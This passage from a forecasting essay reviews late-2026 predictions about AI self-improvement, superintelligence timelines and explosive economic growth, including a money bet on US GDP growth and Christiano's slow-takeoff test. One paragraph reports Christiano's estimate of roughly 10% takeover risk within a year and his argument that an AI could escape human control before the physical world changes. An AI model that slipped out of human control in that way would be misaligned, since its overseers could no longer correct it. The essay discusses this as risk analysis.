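| Keep only the runs of their own model that match METR's result | February 2027 | The model had treated such runs as very unlikely |

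The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of them rely on the same few figures about Anthropic. If METR's estimate is too high, most of the dates are too early. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) adds that Anthropic is about to sell shares to the public, so it benefits from appearing to accelerate.

The last method in the table also has a deeper problem. Even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings, the group's model had given less than a 4% chance to a 1.7-fold speedup by November. When an estimate is that surprising, either the model or the estimate may be wrong. Suppose, again for illustration, that METR would report such a speedup 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. Starting from 4%, the report would raise the chance that the speedup is real to only 25%.

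The true chance is probably higher, since staff surveys and Anthropic's automation figures both support this and the model may have been poor. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion. Until someone finds the mistake, their new dates deserve less confidence than the word "probably" suggests, though bringing them forward was reasonable.

### Other forecasters that month

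Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that AI would change the economy gradually. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers did not slow down. He also thought the risk of AI taking over within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, wanted AI companies to stop working on better algorithms immediately.

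Christiano argues that an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could still become too capable for people to control. If so, people could take little reassurance from an unchanged physical world, because they could lose control of the AI before anything outside the data centre had changed.

Patel, a podcaster, also now expects superintelligence sooner. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put it at least "the better part of a decade" away, but *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) forecasts it by 2030 and possibly in 2027. The main reason for the change was AI's progress in mathematics, from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel accepts that AI has shown little ability to invent new fields of mathematics. Patel thinks this matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand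 things, whereas an AI company mostly wants a method that scores better, even if nobody knows why it works.

One critic, Cindy Wu, replied that defining a good score is most of the difficulty. Patel (2026) answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that useful measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel also funded a study that found better data explained more of the progress in the main stage of training than better model designs did. The data had improved mainly through filtering and machine-made text, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. This supports Patel on how to build better general models, but it does less to answer Wu about medicine or management, where a good score is much harder to define.

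Patel's view is also easy to reconcile with an unchanged world. Patel says today's AI is still worse than people at almost everything and that GPT-6 cannot do a video editor's job. The forecast is that narrow skill at AI research will soon produce much more general ability, so the present state of offices and factories is little evidence for or against it.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz is more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the default. He also thinks that much of the evidence was available months before METR's report, and that forecasters should have revised their forecasts earlier and more gradually. Like Sarma and colleagues, he separates the time until AI has some ability from the time until it affects the physical world.

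Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind was among the better-known sceptics, although he had co-written a leading case for explosive growth. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion hosted by Patel (2026), Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI would set off a large software-driven explosion within three years, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. He predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

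Nathan Lambert, who writes about language models, had raised a more general doubt in September in *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026). Lambert recalls that the main AI dangers people debated in 2023 and 2024 did not appear when expected, and argues that the culture of the leading companies amplifies every concern. Past false alarms are a reason to put less trust in forecasts that give dates for dramatic change. But they don't explain METR's data, and Lambert accepts that thousands of AI agents are already doing fairly productive work at these companies.

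Most forecasters expect the world to keep looking familiar for some time. In a Forecasting Research Institute study, about 80% of each group surveyed expected the end of 2030 to look much like 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026).

### The bet on American growth

In August, some of the people who disagree bet money on whether American output per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll proposed the bet, and *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms as three separate bets at odds of four to one.

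| Bets on explosive growth | Stake | Bets against it | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

The believers in explosive growth win the bet as soon as official figures show that real GDP per person was at least 15% above its previous peak in any quarter through the end of 2033. The previous peak is the highest quarterly figure from at least a year earlier. If output per person fell from 100 to 90 in a recession and then rose to 105, it would have grown by almost 17% but would be only 5% above its peak, so the recovery would not count. The population used to calculate GDP per person includes only humans, even if statisticians someday count AI systems. Payments rise with inflation, and nobody has to set the money aside in advance.

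At these odds, betting on explosive growth pays on average only if its chance is above 20%. Both sides accepted the odds, but each side's real estimate could be far from 20%. Those who bet on explosive growth would collect their winnings in a very rich economy, where an extra $40,000 might matter less to them. Anyone who expects AI to kill everybody has little reason to bet on growth.

The bet is a good test of a growth explosion, but most high forecasts could fail it and still be largely right. If output per person grew by 12% a year for seven years, Americans would be more than twice as rich and Moll would still win, even though such growth would refute Moll and Imas's case against double-digit growth. The bet is therefore a poor test of whether AI will greatly speed up growth.

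Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sides with Moll while calling the disagreement genuine. In November, EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) relayed a description of the bet with larger stakes for Moll, $80,000 against $20,000, and with Patel on MacAskill's side and Robin Hanson on Moll's. The August terms include none of this, so the bet may have grown since. Hanson's side is notable because he once forecast far faster growth than the bet requires, though he did not tie that forecast to 2033.

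Caplan's bet with Holden Karnofsky runs until the end of 2044. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if Caplan finds it plausible that one of several dramatic changes has occurred, such as a fourfold rise in the world's real output. The bet therefore doesn't depend on official statistics, which may miss AI's benefits, but one of the bettors decides who wins.

### Christiano's test in late 2026

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. The test has no result yet, because output is growing far too slowly to double in either period. Even at its unusually strong third-quarter pace of 4.3%, the American economy would take more than 16 years to double.

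Some well-known optimists don't expect this to change immediately. In September Elon Musk guessed that American growth in 2027 would be above 3.3%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk calls for GDP growth above 3.3% next year* (2026). At 3.3%, output doubles in about 21 years. Yet Moll and Imas note that Musk had endorsed a post advising people to expect economic doublings in the 2030s. Anyone who holds both views expects growth to stay fairly ordinary until shortly before it rises sharply.

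The ordinary growth of recent years has made the slow path harder to achieve if an explosion comes soon. The table shows how fast the world economy would have to grow from now on to complete a four-year doubling in time, assuming it grew by 3% in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026.

| Year in which output first doubles | Growth needed beforehand for a slow takeoff |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 83% in 2027 |
| 2029 | 37% a year in 2027 and 2028 |
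| 2030 | 25% a year from 2027 to 2029 |
| 2031 | 19% a year from 2027 to 2030 |

A doubling of output in a single year before 2030 would therefore almost certainly count as a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. But output is unlikely to double that soon, even if superintelligence arrives in 2027. Binder estimates that under full automation, electricity would double in four to five years and then again in a little over two. If output grew at about that pace, it would complete a four-year doubling long before it doubled in a single year. Christiano's test would class that as a slow takeoff, even if the AI behind it had gone from human level to superintelligence in a week.
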